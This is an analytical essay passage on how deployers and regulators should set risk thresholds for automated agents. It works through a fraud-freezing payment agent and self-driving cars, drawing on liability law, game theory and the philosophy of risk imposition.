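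The $90 is the hardest figure to estimate, but a rough estimate is enough. The threshold for everyone would be 13% if the true figure were $50 and 34% if it were $200, and the company's 2.4% is too low in either case. An error about who bears the cost of fraud could matter just as much. If each missed fraud also cost a victim $400 that the company did not repay, *B* would be $800 and the threshold would fall to 11%. Counting everyone's costs can therefore justify more freezes as well as fewer.

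Standard software such as scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library, can do the calculation by tuning a threshold to whatever gains and costs the programmer enters. Probabl's *Cost-sensitive learning to optimize business metrics*, a tutorial on card fraud, describes the aim as maximising a gain or minimising a cost under a "business metric". A programmer who takes that phrase literally will enter only the business's own cost of a wrongful freeze, $10, and the resulting threshold will leave out the cost to the cardholder.

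### Real losses and transfers

Some losses to third parties are matched by somebody else's gain. If a buyer's agent bargains a seller down from $100 to $90, the seller is $10 worse off and the buyer is $10 better off. Economists call this a transfer. It does not belong in *C* when the aim is to find the net loss across everyone. It may still be unfair, especially if the money moves from poorer people to richer ones, so an auditor should record it separately.

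Hard bargaining destroys value when it stops a worthwhile deal. If the buyer values the goods at $120 and the seller can supply them for $80, a sale at any price in between creates $40 of value. An aggressive setting that gets a better price but makes one in five negotiations fail destroys an average of $8 of value per negotiation.

Deceit can destroy value even when the deal goes through. Suppose an agent lies to sell a machine for $100. The machine cost $80 to make and is worth only $60 to the buyer. The seller gains $20 and the buyer loses $40, so together they are $20 worse off. Other buyers may then pay for inspections they would not otherwise have needed.

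The cost of a wrongful freeze is mostly a real loss, because nobody gains the hours that a customer spends on the phone. But any late fee the nurse pays her landlord is a transfer. If such fees made up $30 of the $90, the real loss from a wrongful freeze would be $70 in total, and the threshold would fall from 20% to about 15%.

In fraud, the thief gains what the victim loses, but the 20% figure leaves out the thief's gain. Counting it would imply that stopping fraud saves very little, which would support a much higher threshold. Leaving it out is a moral judgment that most people would share, and anyone who uses the formula to defend a threshold should state it openly.

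### When the parties could bargain

The economist Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that the people affected by an externality can sometimes bargain it away. Freezing the 100 accounts in the earlier example is worth $3,100 to the company and costs the innocent holders $8,100. If the law allowed the freeze, the holders could jointly pay the company $5,000 to leave the accounts alone, and both sides would be better off. If the law instead gave holders a right not to have their accounts frozen, the company would have to pay them at least $8,100 for permission, which is more than the freeze is worth to it. The accounts stay open under either rule, and the law affects only whether the holders have to pay for that.

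This is a serious objection to regulating every aggressive setting, and it holds for some counterparties. An online marketplace that sends a payment company thousands of payments a day can negotiate how quickly staff must review a frozen account. A supplier can refuse to deal with a purchasing agent that keeps reopening agreed prices. Such parties know about the risk and have something to bargain with, so regulators can leave them more freedom.

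The account holders are in a much weaker position. They don't know that the agent has marked them as suspicious, and they would have to find one another and agree on how to share the payment. The ten fraudsters would gladly contribute too, so the company couldn't use an offer to pay to tell who is honest. Customers could in principle bargain by moving to a company with a better threshold, but companies don't usually publish their thresholds or their rates of wrongful freezes. A rule requiring them to publish the rates would make such bargaining easier, but it wouldn't help a pedestrian, who cannot negotiate with every car on the street.

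### What compensation changes

If people cannot bargain beforehand, the law can make the company pay afterwards. If the company expects to compensate 30% of wronged customers for their full $90 loss, a wrongful freeze costs it an average of $10 + 0.3 × $90 = $37. Its threshold then rises from 2.4% to 37/437, or about 8.5%. This is a large improvement, but the company still ignores the losses of customers who never claim.

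If every wronged customer received $90, the company would face the full $100 cost and choose 20% out of self-interest. It would also choose 20% if only 30% of them claimed and each claimant received $300, since it would still pay an average of $90 per wronged customer (0.3 × $300). The second arrangement corrects the company's incentive but leaves 70% of the wronged customers with nothing.

Compensation also answers an objection to adding up costs. *The Domain of Torts* argues that tort law, which covers compensation for wrongs such as accidents, does not weigh a purely private benefit against a victim's harm. Someone who exposes another person to a risk that the other does not impose in return is liable, however valuable the benefit. On that view, the company owes the nurse her $90 even if it saved $400 and freezing her account was a good bet. A company that always paid would still set its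 threshold at 20%, so the two approaches disagree more about who should bear the cost of a reasonable mistake than about how many accounts the agent should freeze.

### Deployers that cannot pay

Liability works only if the deployer can pay for the harm its agent causes. Suppose an agent will earn its deployer $50,000 but has a 1% chance of causing $10 million of harm. The expected harm is $100,000, so running the agent leaves society $50,000 worse off on average. If the deployer has only $1 million, it can lose no more than that. Its expected payment is 1% of $1 million, or $10,000, so it expects to come out $40,000 ahead.

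Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyses parties who cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. They may take up activities they should avoid, and may take too little care once they have started. The second effect depends on whether the legal rule is strict liability, under which an injurer pays for any harm it causes, or negligence, under which it pays only if it took less care than the law requires.

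Suppose the deployer could spend $9,000 on a safeguard that cuts the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.2%. The safeguard prevents $80,000 of expected harm, so it is worth buying. Under strict liability, it reduces the deployer's expected payment by only $8,000, from $10,000 to $2,000, so the deployer doesn't buy it. Under a negligence rule that treats the safeguard as due care, buying it eliminates the whole $10,000 expected payment, so the deployer buys it. Shavell shows more generally that a negligence rule can induce proper care even from injurers who could not pay for all the harm, unless their assets are too small. But a negligence rule does not stop the deployer from running an agent that should not run at all, because a deployer who takes due care pays nothing for the harm the agent causes.

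Insurance could cover losses that a deployer cannot pay, but a deployer with few assets has little reason to buy it. If it has $1 million and buys $10 million of cover, nine-tenths of the premium goes toward losses it would never have paid itself. If the law required full cover, a fair premium would be $100,000, and the deployer would drop a project that earns only $50,000.

Compulsory insurance has a drawback when the insurer can't observe how careful the deployer is. A fully insured deployer whose premium stays the same whether or not it buys a $9,000 safeguard will not buy one, and may take less care than it would if its own $1 million were at risk. Shavell notes that insurers can check a physical safety device more easily than a firm's behaviour. An insurer could similarly confirm that a payment network enforces a spending cap, but would find it harder to check how carefully employees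 review the agent's decisions.

The law could instead require deployers to hold minimum assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such a rule can exclude parties who ought to take part. If the same agent earned $150,000, it would be worth running despite the expected harm of $100,000, but a $10 million asset requirement would exclude its deployer.

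Another remedy in *The Judgment Proof Problem* is to extend liability to someone who has assets and some control over the injurer. An agent's developer might qualify if it can limit what deployers do with the agent. A developer that gives away a model and never learns who runs it has much less control, so making that developer liable would do less to reduce the risk.

### Choosing between liability and regulation

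A regulator can also set the limits directly, before any harm occurs. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) identifies four factors that determine whether regulation or liability works better. The table applies them to wrongful freezes.

| Consideration | Regulation is stronger when | The payment company |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | the authority knows more than the parties | The company knows its own fraud best, but a regulator can compare wrongful freezes across companies |
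| Ability to pay | injurers could not pay for the harm | A large company can pay $90 claims; a start-up that freezes thousands of accounts by mistake may not |
| Chance of escaping a lawsuit | many victims will never sue | Hardly anyone will sue over $90 |
| Administrative costs | checking compliance is cheaper than handling claims | One audit may cost less than thousands of small disputes |

The third row is decisive here because small losses spread over many people rarely lead to lawsuits, even when the total is large. If an agent instead caused one business a loss of $5 million, the victim would have a strong reason to sue, and the company's better knowledge of its own systems would favour liability.

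Regulation and liability can be combined, and *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) shows that using both is generally better than using either alone. Regulation falls short because the regulator does not know enough about the risk, and liability because some injurers escape suit or cannot pay. In the example, a regulator that did not trust its own estimate of 20% could forbid freezes below a 10% probability of fraud. A company that expected to compensate 30% of its wronged customers would then have to raise its threshold from 8.5% to 10%. Companies whose mistakes cost them more in compensation would still have a reason to stay above the minimum.

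### Races between settings

The company's choice of threshold can also affect its rivals. Suppose fraudsters move to whichever of two payment companies is slower to freeze accounts. A company that freezes on weak evidence drives some of its fraud to the other. If both do it, the fraudsters have no reason to move, and both companies have angry customers and a backlog of reviews. The table shows each company's yearly profit in millions of dollars, with company A's first. "Cautious" means freezing only on strong evidence.

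| | B is cautious | B is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | 10, 10 | 5, 12 |
| **A is aggressive** | 12, 5 | 7, 7 |

If B is cautious, A earns 12 by being aggressive and 10 by being cautious. If B is aggressive, A earns 7 by being aggressive and 5 by being cautious. A therefore earns more by being aggressive whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both choose aggression and earn 7, when each would have earned 10 if both had been cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when neither is reckless or badly informed.

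A penalty of more than 2 for an aggressive setting would change both companies' choices. With a penalty of 3, an aggressive company earns 9 against a cautious rival and 4 against an aggressive one, so caution is better in both cases. The companies should welcome such a rule. They might also both stay cautious without it if they dealt with each other for years and could see each other's settings, because either could respond to aggression by becoming aggressive too. Companies usually keep their settings secret, which makes this harder.

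A regulator should be wary when companies ask for help in ending a race. The table covers only the two companies' payoffs, and two shops that cut prices against each other may have exactly the same payoffs while their customers benefit. If third parties gain from the aggressive settings, a rule that enforces caution protects a cartel. With wrongful freezes, third parties lose too, so the case for a common floor is much stronger.

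### The case of self-driving cars

The best-known argument of this kind concerns cars that may have to choose between killing a passenger and killing people outside. *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* sets out three options: each owner chooses a personal ethics setting, all cars have the same mandatory ethics setting, or cars have none. The terms "personal ethics setting" and "mandatory ethics setting" come from Gogoll and Müller, who argue for a mandatory setting that minimises expected deaths.

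Gogoll and Müller's argument for a mandatory setting appeals to each person's own interest. If owners could choose, most would want a car that protected its passengers, whatever other people chose. Everyone would then face greater danger from everyone else's cars, so personal settings would lead to a prisoner's dilemma. A mandatory setting that minimised deaths could leave each person safer. For example, if a crash must kill either one passenger or two pedestrians, someone who is equally likely to be any of the three has a two-thirds chance of dying if the car protects its passenger, and a one-third chance if it minimises deaths. Gogoll and Müller doubt that carmakers could solve the problem with a voluntary standard, because they are scattered around the world and the standard would go against what buyers want.

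The argument depends on people taking turns in the different roles. It is weaker for someone who drives everywhere and rarely walks, and it fails completely for the account-freezing agent, because the payment company never has its own money frozen. A company that faces no race has nothing to gain from a common floor, so a lawmaker has to justify the floor by the harm to customers rather than by any benefit to the company.

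*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* rejects both personal and mandatory ethics settings, on grounds of both duty and consequences, and defends having none. A carmaker can decline to program for rare dilemmas, but an agent can't screen for fraud without a threshold or drive without a speed.

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of US residents on what they want from self-driving cars. In the first, 76% of 182 participants said it would be more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In a second survey, only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian. In another, participants imagined riding with a family member and rated, on a scale up to 100, how likely they were to buy a car that protected its passengers and one that minimised deaths. The median ratings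 were 50 for the protective car and 19 for the other.

A further survey asked 267 people to divide 100 points among different ways of programming a car. Killing the passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but only 33 as a program to buy. As Gogoll and Müller's argument predicts, people want others to be cautious on their behalf but prefer not to do the same for others.

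The surveys also give reasons to doubt that the law should require self-driving cars to sacrifice their passengers to save more people. Most participants did not want such a law, and in the last survey the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without it and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that regulation might be necessary but could also lead to more deaths, by delaying a technology that would prevent many ordinary crashes. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some country, self-driving cars that protect their passengers would kill 100, and cars that minimise deaths would kill 98. If the stricter rule delayed the switch by one year, about 900 more people would die. The rule would then save two people a year, so it would take 450 years to make up for those deaths.

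It is much less certain that a rule would delay the switch. The participants were paid 25 cents to imagine buying cars that were not yet on sale, and the questions drew their attention to their own deaths. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the gap reflects opinion at the start of a public debate and might not last. Their scenarios also left out uncertainty, which is central to everyday settings such as speed and following distance. However, the basic conflict does not seem to be unique to Americans. *Milestones in Autonomous Driving and Intelligent Vehicles* (2023) reports that Morita and Managi found broadly similar results in Japan, although Japanese participants, unlike Americans, did not show a stronger preference for self-protective cars when travelling with family.

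A lawmaker considering a floor should therefore ask whether it would make deployers or users abandon an agent that does more good than harm. The payment company would have no reason to switch its agent off at a required threshold of 20%, because each freeze would save the company at least $80 in expected fraud losses and cost it at most $8 in expected staff time.

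## Whose attitude to risk should count

The 20% threshold minimises the average combined loss to the payment company and its customers. Someone could accept every figure behind it and still want a different threshold, because an average doesn't reflect how much people mind risk. Whoever sets the threshold therefore has to decide whose attitude to risk to use. The company could use its own, or that of the people whose accounts it may freeze. It could instead ask whether those people get a fair return for the risk they carry.

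### How an attitude to risk moves the threshold

In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, the philosopher Buchak (2019) illustrates risk attitudes with someone choosing between music school and law school. Success would be worth 10 to her in music and 1 in law, and failure in either would be worth 0. Her chance of success is 10% in music and 99% in law, so music has a slightly higher expected value (0.1 × 10 = 1) than law (0.99 × 1 = 0.99). But a risk-averse person gives a good outcome less weight than its probability. If she squares the probabilities, law is worth much more (0.99² × 1 ≈ 0.98) than music (0.1² × 10 = 0.1). Buchak argues that a wide range of such weightings is reasonable, and sees little hope that people will converge on one.

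The same method works for account freezes. Leaving an account alone risks a loss of $400, while freezing it risks a loss of $100, made up of $10 for the company and $90 for the customer. If the account is fraudulent with probability *p*, a freeze turns out well with probability *p*, and leaving the account alone turns out well with probability 1 − *p*. Someone who squares the probability of the good outcome will freeze the account when

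100 × (1 − *p*²) < 400 × (1 − (1 − *p*)²),

which is true when *p* is above about 13%. Without the squares, the inequality gives 20% again. Risk aversion leads to more freezes here because the largest possible loss is a missed fraud. A company that counts every cost and then applies a cautious attitude will therefore freeze more innocent customers' accounts than a risk-neutral one.

### The deployer's or user's attitude

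Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models of how an agent's attitude to risk should relate to its user's. A proxy agent represents its user, as a lawyer or a personal assistant does, and should take the risks the user would take. An assistant that writes emails in someone's name represents them badly if it is much bolder than they are. An off-the-shelf tool, by contrast, only has to produce good results. Its developer sets its attitude to risk or offers a few fixed versions, as a pension provider offers a few ready-made portfolios.

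The choice between the models depends partly on why people care about risk. Suppose a financial adviser secretly stakes a cautious client's retirement savings on a risky bet, and the bet pays off. The client has lost nothing if she cares only about the money, but she has lost something if she also cares about not having her savings gambled with. Clatterbuck and colleagues think the first view suits tools and the second suits proxies.

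Both models mainly concern whoever the agent works for. A fraud agent works for the payment company, and faithfully copying the company's attitude to risk could make matters worse for everyone else. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of a car owner who is very averse to being late. The car calculates that driving 30 mph over the speed limit gives the best chance of arriving on time, and so endangers other road users by following its owner's attitude.

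In a well-known 2017 proposal, Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor argued for letting users choose. Their self-driving car would have an "ethical knob" that passengers could set to favour other people, to favour themselves, or to be impartial. The car would follow the setting if it could not avoid a crash. People disagree about what a car should do in such a crash, and the knob would leave the decision to someone whose own life is at stake. They also argued that courts may excuse a driver who saves himself by harming someone else in an emergency, but a manufacturer that made the same choice in advance for all its customers would find it harder to claim that excuse.

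Suppose that swerving would give the passenger a 10% chance of dying, and staying on course would give a pedestrian a 30% chance. A car that values both lives equally would swerve. If the passenger has set the knob so that their own life counts for more than three times the pedestrian's, the car would stay on course. The knob changes how much other people's lives count, not the attitude to risk. Many commercial risk settings probably do the same.

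The usual defence of user choice is liberty. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that welfare economists who defer to people's own risk attitudes do so mainly to avoid paternalism, which means overriding someone's choice for that person's own good. This is a good reason to let an investor choose a risky pension, but not to let a car owner endanger a pedestrian, because a rule that protects the pedestrian isn't paternalistic towards the owner. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), the classic defence of letting people run their own risks, allows society to intervene when someone's conduct harms others. On this argument, the owner may set the car to give other people more protection, provided no children are riding in it, but has no right to set it to give them less.

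Drivers choose their own speed without asking the pedestrians they endanger, and a defender of user-set risk tolerance could cite this as a precedent. But drivers choose within a limit that someone else has set. Clatterbuck and colleagues observe that driving 30 mph over the limit counts as reckless, while 15 mph over is harder to judge. Liberty may justify some discretion within a permitted range, but lawmakers need another basis for deciding where that range should end.

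The payment company's claim is weaker than the car owner's. It has no life at stake, and a $400 loss matters little to a firm that absorbs thousands of them. If it lowered the threshold from 20% to 13% because it disliked risk, it would freeze accounts with, say, a 15% chance of fraud. Freezing 100 such accounts would prevent $6,000 of fraud but cost $8,500, and 85 innocent customers would bear $7,650 of that cost.

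### The affected person's attitude

If the company's attitude to risk shouldn't decide, perhaps the customer's should. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), by the philosopher Johanna Thoma, sets out three possible rules for choosing on another person's behalf: the chooser may use any rational attitude to risk, must use one particular attitude, or must defer to the other person's.

Buchak (2017) combines the last two. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, she imagines treating an acquaintance's sore shoulder without knowing whether he has a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm but would mildly relieve a pulled muscle. Some people would reasonably try heat on themselves, but Buchak thinks they should use ice on the acquaintance unless they know he would take the risk.

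She generalises this into her Risk Principle. Anyone deciding for another person should use that person's real attitude to risk if they know it, and otherwise assume the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason. Her later paper adds the case of a carpool driver who finds that the back seatbelts don't work. The driver would need everyone's permission to set off before they were fixed, but nobody's permission to fix them and arrive late, even if all the passengers would rather have taken the risk.

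The words "within reason" keep the principle from forbidding all risk. Someone who never leaves home for fear of a car accident is too cautious to set the standard. Buchak suggests, very speculatively, that a person can reasonably care up to about five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half. In the threshold calculation, this limit roughly means raising the probability of the good outcome to the power of 2.5 instead of squaring it.

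The principle is easiest to apply when a freeze protects the account holder herself. Suppose a thief may have the nurse's password. A theft would cost her $400 that the company does not repay, and a wrongful freeze would cost her $90. To minimize her average loss, the agent should freeze her account when the chance of theft is above 18%. With the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk, it should freeze the account above about 10%. If she has told the company that she would rather run the risk than lose access to her money, the agent should use her attitude instead.

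Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the principle covers only the harm of exposing people to losses, not the harm of denying them a chance to gain. They cite an investment firm's hypothetical figures for $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014. A conservative portfolio would have grown to about $390,000 and an aggressive one to about $892,000, though the maximum loss was 14% for the conservative portfolio and 44% for the aggressive one. A client who was happy to take risks could fairly complain about an adviser who assumed the opposite. Clatterbuck and colleagues add that treating a lost gain as less serious than a loss is already a strong form of risk aversion, so the principle assumes the attitude it recommends. Buchak admits that she can't explain the asymmetry, and appeals to how people ordinarily decide for others and what they complain about.

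The objection is reasonable for pensions, but it doesn't apply to a third party who has no share in the gain. When the company is protecting only its own $400, a freeze exposes the nurse to a possible $90 loss with nothing to gain. Even someone who likes taking risks wouldn't want that, so it doesn't help the company to argue that its customers are bolder than Buchak assumes.

This creates a different problem. The Risk Principle now seems to forbid every freeze, but it also seems to forbid leaving accounts open, because the pensioner who is about to send her savings to a fraudster could lose everything if his account isn't frozen.

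Letting the most cautious person decide for the group won't solve this. *What we together risk* (2021), an essay on a philosophy blog, states such a rule for two people who agree on the odds and on how good each outcome would be, but rejects it. The rule wouldn't cover the nurse and the pensioner in any case, because they stand to lose different things, even if they mind risk equally.

Buchak argues that future people's preferences about climate risk must count for at least as much as present people's, because future people are at least as numerous and have more at stake. In her example, unlimited carbon emissions carry a 5% chance of a disaster that takes 10,000 units of well-being from future people and 1,000 from present people, and otherwise give everyone 500. Limiting emissions cuts the chance of disaster to 1% but gives up the 500. On average, both groups do better with unlimited emissions,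 but if future people are as cautious as is reasonable, they strongly prefer the limits. Buchak does not insist that one person's caution must bind everyone, because that would ignore the preferences of people who are willing to take more risk.

A risk committee can use the same test by asking who bears the bad outcomes of a setting, how many people that is, and how much they stand to lose compared with those who gain. When a freeze protects only the company, its customers are the ones at risk. There are many of them, and a week without money can hurt them far more than losing $400 hurts the company. The committee should therefore give their caution at least as much weight as the company's.

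### Guessing how cautious other people are

The Risk Principle allows a bolder choice only when the chooser knows that the other person would accept it. Experiments on people who choose for others give reasons to doubt that deployers know their customers well enough to meet this condition, though they will often believe that they do.

Most of these experiments compare the risks people take for themselves with those they take for someone else. Researchers express the gap in standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals vary. For example, a gap of 0.33 towards caution means the average person choosing for someone else is more cautious than about 63% of people choosing for themselves.

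*Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) pooled 49 studies with 7,576 participants. *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gives the results of Pavel Atanasov's analysis of 18 studies with 4,784 participants.

| Analysis | Type of decision | Choices for others, compared with choices for oneself | Gap |
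|---|---|---|---|
| Atanasov | All | More cautious | 0.15 |
| Atanasov | Losses possible | More cautious | 0.33 |
| Batteux and colleagues | All | No difference | 0.01 |
| Batteux and colleagues | Relationships | Riskier | 0.55 |
| Batteux and colleagues | Medical | More cautious | 0.27 |
| Batteux and colleagues | Money | No difference | 0.01 |
| Batteux and colleagues | Money, described as a loss | More cautious | 0.26 |

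*(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (Mayiwar, 2025) reports that a further meta-analysis, Evan Polman and Kaiyang Wu's *Decision making for others involving risk* (2020), found an average gap of 0.10, which is also very small. The gap varies widely between contexts, so a deployer can't assume that people are generally more careful with others' interests than with their own. Almost all the financial studies used only two- or three-digit sums, and those that paid out real money usually paid single-digit amounts. The finding about relationships comes from a single set of scenarios that researchers have reused or adapted.

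These studies test whether people choose differently for others than for themselves, not whether they choose what the others would want. If everyone chose for a random stranger according to their own attitude to risk, the average gap between choices for oneself and for others would be zero, but many strangers would get a choice they disliked.

Other studies suggest that people may underestimate how cautious strangers are. *Deciding for others as a neutral party recruits risk-neutral perspective-taking* cites research by Christopher Hsee and Elke Weber in which people tended to think others were less risk-averse than themselves. In *Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making*, risk-averse participants took more risk for a stranger than for themselves, and risk-seeking participants took less. Both groups chose for a friend as they did for themselves. Since most people are risk-averse, someone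 who chooses for a stranger in a more risk-neutral way will tend to take more risk than the stranger would.

Mayiwar found little sign that experience of deciding for others helps. The 1,337 participants in four experiments in Norway were financial advisers, local government leaders, hospital leaders and a mixed group of employees and managers. They chose between a safe and a risky option in scenarios about pensions, layoffs or pay, either for themselves or for a client or colleague. Whom they were choosing for made no significant difference in any experiment on the main measure, a nine-point scale of preference for the risky option. But in all four, people preferred the risky option more when the same outcomes were described as losses instead of gains. The choices were hypothetical, but the payment company's fraud team might similarly pick one threshold after reading a report on "fraud missed"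 and another after reading the same figures as "fraud stopped".

Being more cautious for someone else than for oneself can leave that person worse off. Olschewski, Dietsch and Ludvig (2019), in *Anti-social motives explain increased risk aversion for others in decisions from experience*, had people learn the odds by sampling outcomes. On average, people were more cautious for others only when the risky option had the higher expected value, so their caution lowered the other person's expected payoff. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of information presentation on self-other risk decision-making*, also found more caution for others when people learned the odds from experience, but the difference disappeared when people were also given a description of the odds. A fraud analyst who has handled hundreds of cases may therefore choose differently for customers than a manager who reads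 a monthly summary.

In these studies, any gains or losses usually went to the recipient. A deployer that profits when customers carry more risk also has a motive to overestimate how much risk they will accept. Holding people accountable for their choices may help. Batteux and colleagues describe an investment experiment in which participants took more risk for others than for themselves, but not when the researchers held them accountable.

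The deployer could ask people directly how much risk they would accept, but Clatterbuck and colleagues find that hypothetical choices don't predict actual ones. People's attitudes also change with the stakes, so a customer who doesn't mind losing $10 may be very cautious about her rent. In a 1980 study that Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, Hans Binswanger offered farmers in India real lotteries with prizes that sometimes exceeded a month's income. Nearly all the farmers were risk-averse, and they became more so as the stakes rose.

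A survey of the average customer isn't enough to set an agent's risk tolerance. Buchak thinks it is fair to buy a stranger chocolate ice cream because most people prefer it, but not to impose a risk on someone because most people would accept it, when a sizable minority would refuse. The company has a stronger justification when it relies on choices a particular customer has made, such as turning on an optional security check that sometimes locks her out.

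### Consent and fair exchange

Instead of guessing, the company could ask for permission. If the nurse understands the risk and could easily refuse, her agreement is enough for risks that fall on her alone. But a rule that everyone affected must agree would forbid almost everything. Suppose a setting affects 5,000 people, and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Vetoes could also block every option, including doing nothing, if the nurse vetoed freezing the account and the pensioner vetoed leaving it open. And anyone with a veto could demand a high price for giving it up.

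Weaker forms of consent, such as accepting the terms of service, don't solve the problem. Taking part in an activity doesn't show that someone accepts its risks either. Clatterbuck and colleagues mention that traffic in Chicago sometimes moves at 20 mph over the speed limit, and cautious drivers have to keep up because driving much slower is dangerous too. They expect that agents with a high risk tolerance could put similar pressure on people in markets.

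In 2003, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed an alternative to the veto. He holds that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of "an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage". She need not gain from each risk. A pedestrian gains nothing from a particular stranger's car, but she benefits from a transport system that brings her food and ambulances. The condition is stricter than weighing total harms against total benefits, because a large gain to the company doesn't count unless some of it reaches the people at risk. The system must also be equitable, so it can't expose a few of them to most of the danger.

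The payment company can test its setting against this condition. With an 80% threshold on its own estimates, the agent froze about 15,000 innocent accounts in a million, so each customer had a 1.5% chance of losing $90, an average loss of $1.35. A customer at Buchak's limit of reasonable caution would want about $3.34 to accept that risk. The company gained only 15 cents per account, too little to cover either amount, so it couldn't have made the setting a fair exchange by cutting fees.

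A more accurate agent could pass. Suppose it froze 1,000 out of a million accounts, and half of the frozen accounts were fraudulent. The company would save $200,000 in fraud and spend $5,000 on the wrongful freezes, a gain of 19.5 cents per account. The average customer would lose 4.5 cents, and the most cautious reasonable customer would want about 11 cents in compensation. If the company cut its fees by 12 cents, even that customer would be better off, and the company would keep 7.5 cents per account.

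The exchange might still not be equitable, and a company that looked only at its average customer would miss this. Suppose that 10,000 customers regularly receive money from abroad, and that half of the 500 wrongful freezes hit them. Each would have a 2.5% chance of a freeze and an average loss of $2.25, but would get the same 12 cents as everyone else.

Compensating the wronged customers directly would work better than cutting the fee. Paying $90 to each of the 500 would cost $45,000, while the fee cut would cost $120,000. Compensation is cheaper because it removes the risk instead of paying people to accept it, and it reaches customers with family abroad in proportion to their losses. It also makes everyone's attitude to risk almost irrelevant, since a person who is sure to get her money back has little reason to be cautious. The payment has to be prompt and automatic, and it has to cover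 the customer's real loss, which may be far more than $90 if she misses her rent. No payment can compensate a pedestrian killed by a car, so the way the car drives has to reflect the pedestrian's caution.

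## When one setting decides thousands of cases

A human fraud analyst judges one account at a time, while an automated system applies the same threshold to every account. A gamble that looks reckless in a single case can be almost sure to turn out better over thousands. The right amount of caution may therefore depend on whether the person choosing it is considering one case or all of them.

### The moral proxy problem

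Thoma, in *Risk imposition by artificial agents*, treats an artificial agent as a moral proxy, something that makes morally significant choices on a human's behalf. The moral proxy problem is to work out which human that is. It could be the low-level chooser, such as a driver or a rescue coordinator, who would have faced the individual choice if the agent didn't exist. Or it could be the high-level chooser, such as a designer or a regulator, who decides how agents will act in all such cases. With account freezes, the low-level chooser is the analyst who would once have looked at the nurse's account, and the high-level chooser is whoever sets the threshold.

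The answer matters because designers usually write an objective function, a formula that scores outcomes, and program or train the agent to maximise the expected score. Such an agent is risk-neutral about whatever the formula measures. Thoma argues that this is a substantial commitment, because people are often risk-averse and it isn't obviously irrational or immoral to be so. Her examples measure outcomes in lives saved and value each life equally, so we can't explain this risk aversion by saying that a third life saved is worth less than the first.

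### A hundred rescues

A rescue centre has one team, which it can send to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people, and otherwise it will save nobody. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, so a risk-neutral centre always picks it. Many human coordinators would save the one person for certain, and Thoma sees nothing obviously wrong with that. For readers who object, she lowers the chance of saving three to 34%, which makes the averages almost equal (1.02 against 1).

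Now suppose that someone has to settle 100 such choices at once, that the outcomes are independent, and that the same policy applies to all of them. The safe policy saves exactly 100 people. The risky policy saves 150 on average, and does worse than the safe one only if 33 or fewer of the 100 attempts succeed, since 3 × 33 = 99. The binomial distribution gives the probability of that:

P(*X* ≤ 33) = Σ C(100, *k*) × 0.5¹⁰⁰, summed from *k* = 0 to 33, ≈ 0.044%.

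Over 100 rescues, the risky policy has about a 1 in 2,300 chance of doing worse than the safe one. Thoma gives the chance as less than 0.5%, which is correct but understates her case, because 0.5% is about ten times the actual figure. The chance of doing worse is 50% with one rescue and still 17% with ten.

In her 34% version, however, the risky policy would have about a 46% chance of doing worse over 100 rescues, and it would take roughly 27,000 rescues to bring that chance below 1%. A city that expects a few dozen such emergencies in a decade can't use the long run to justify the risky policy when the averages are this close.

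### Changing lanes 100,000 times

In Thoma's other case, a self-driving car approaches a person standing beside a broken-down vehicle. If it stays in its lane, there is a 0.3% chance that the person stumbles into the road and dies. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1% chance that a car coming from behind hits it and both people in that car die. Changing lanes causes fewer deaths on average (0.002 against 0.003), but a risk-averse driver might stay in lane to rule out killing two people.

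The binomial distribution gives these results for 100,000 independent cases:

| Policy | Expected deaths | Standard deviation | Chance of crossing 250 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay in lane | 300 | 17 | 0.14% (fewer than 250) |
| Always change lanes | 200 | 20 | 0.68% (more than 250) |

Thoma's rounded figures are 0.1% and 0.7%. If the two death tolls are independent, the chance that changing lanes kills more people than staying in lane is about 0.01%.

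Thoma concludes that a high-level chooser should make agents risk-neutral in individual choices, even if the chooser is risk-averse. As cases add up, the spread of the total grows much more slowly than the total itself, so very little risk remains. A very cautious designer comparing the two totals would still choose about 200 deaths over about 300.

### What each answer gives up

If agents act on behalf of individual users, they may sometimes have to be risk-averse, and the designer then has to build a fleet that will almost certainly kill more people than necessary. In favour of letting users choose, Thoma mentions that reasonable people disagree about risk and that a technology company arguably shouldn't settle the matter for all of them. Users are also closer to the harm, because they decide to put the agent to work and may have to live with the memory of what it did.

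If agents act for the high-level chooser, the combined results are better, but a company or a government now controls choices that individuals used to make. Some users will own a car that makes decisions they would never have made. Thoma's main argument for having agents act for the high-level chooser is that designers do face the combined choice, whether or not they think of it that way. Another reason is that luck determines which owners' cars end up in dangerous situations. Two people may own identical cars, and if only one of them ever meets a stumbling pedestrian, it seems unfair to hold that owner responsible and not the other.

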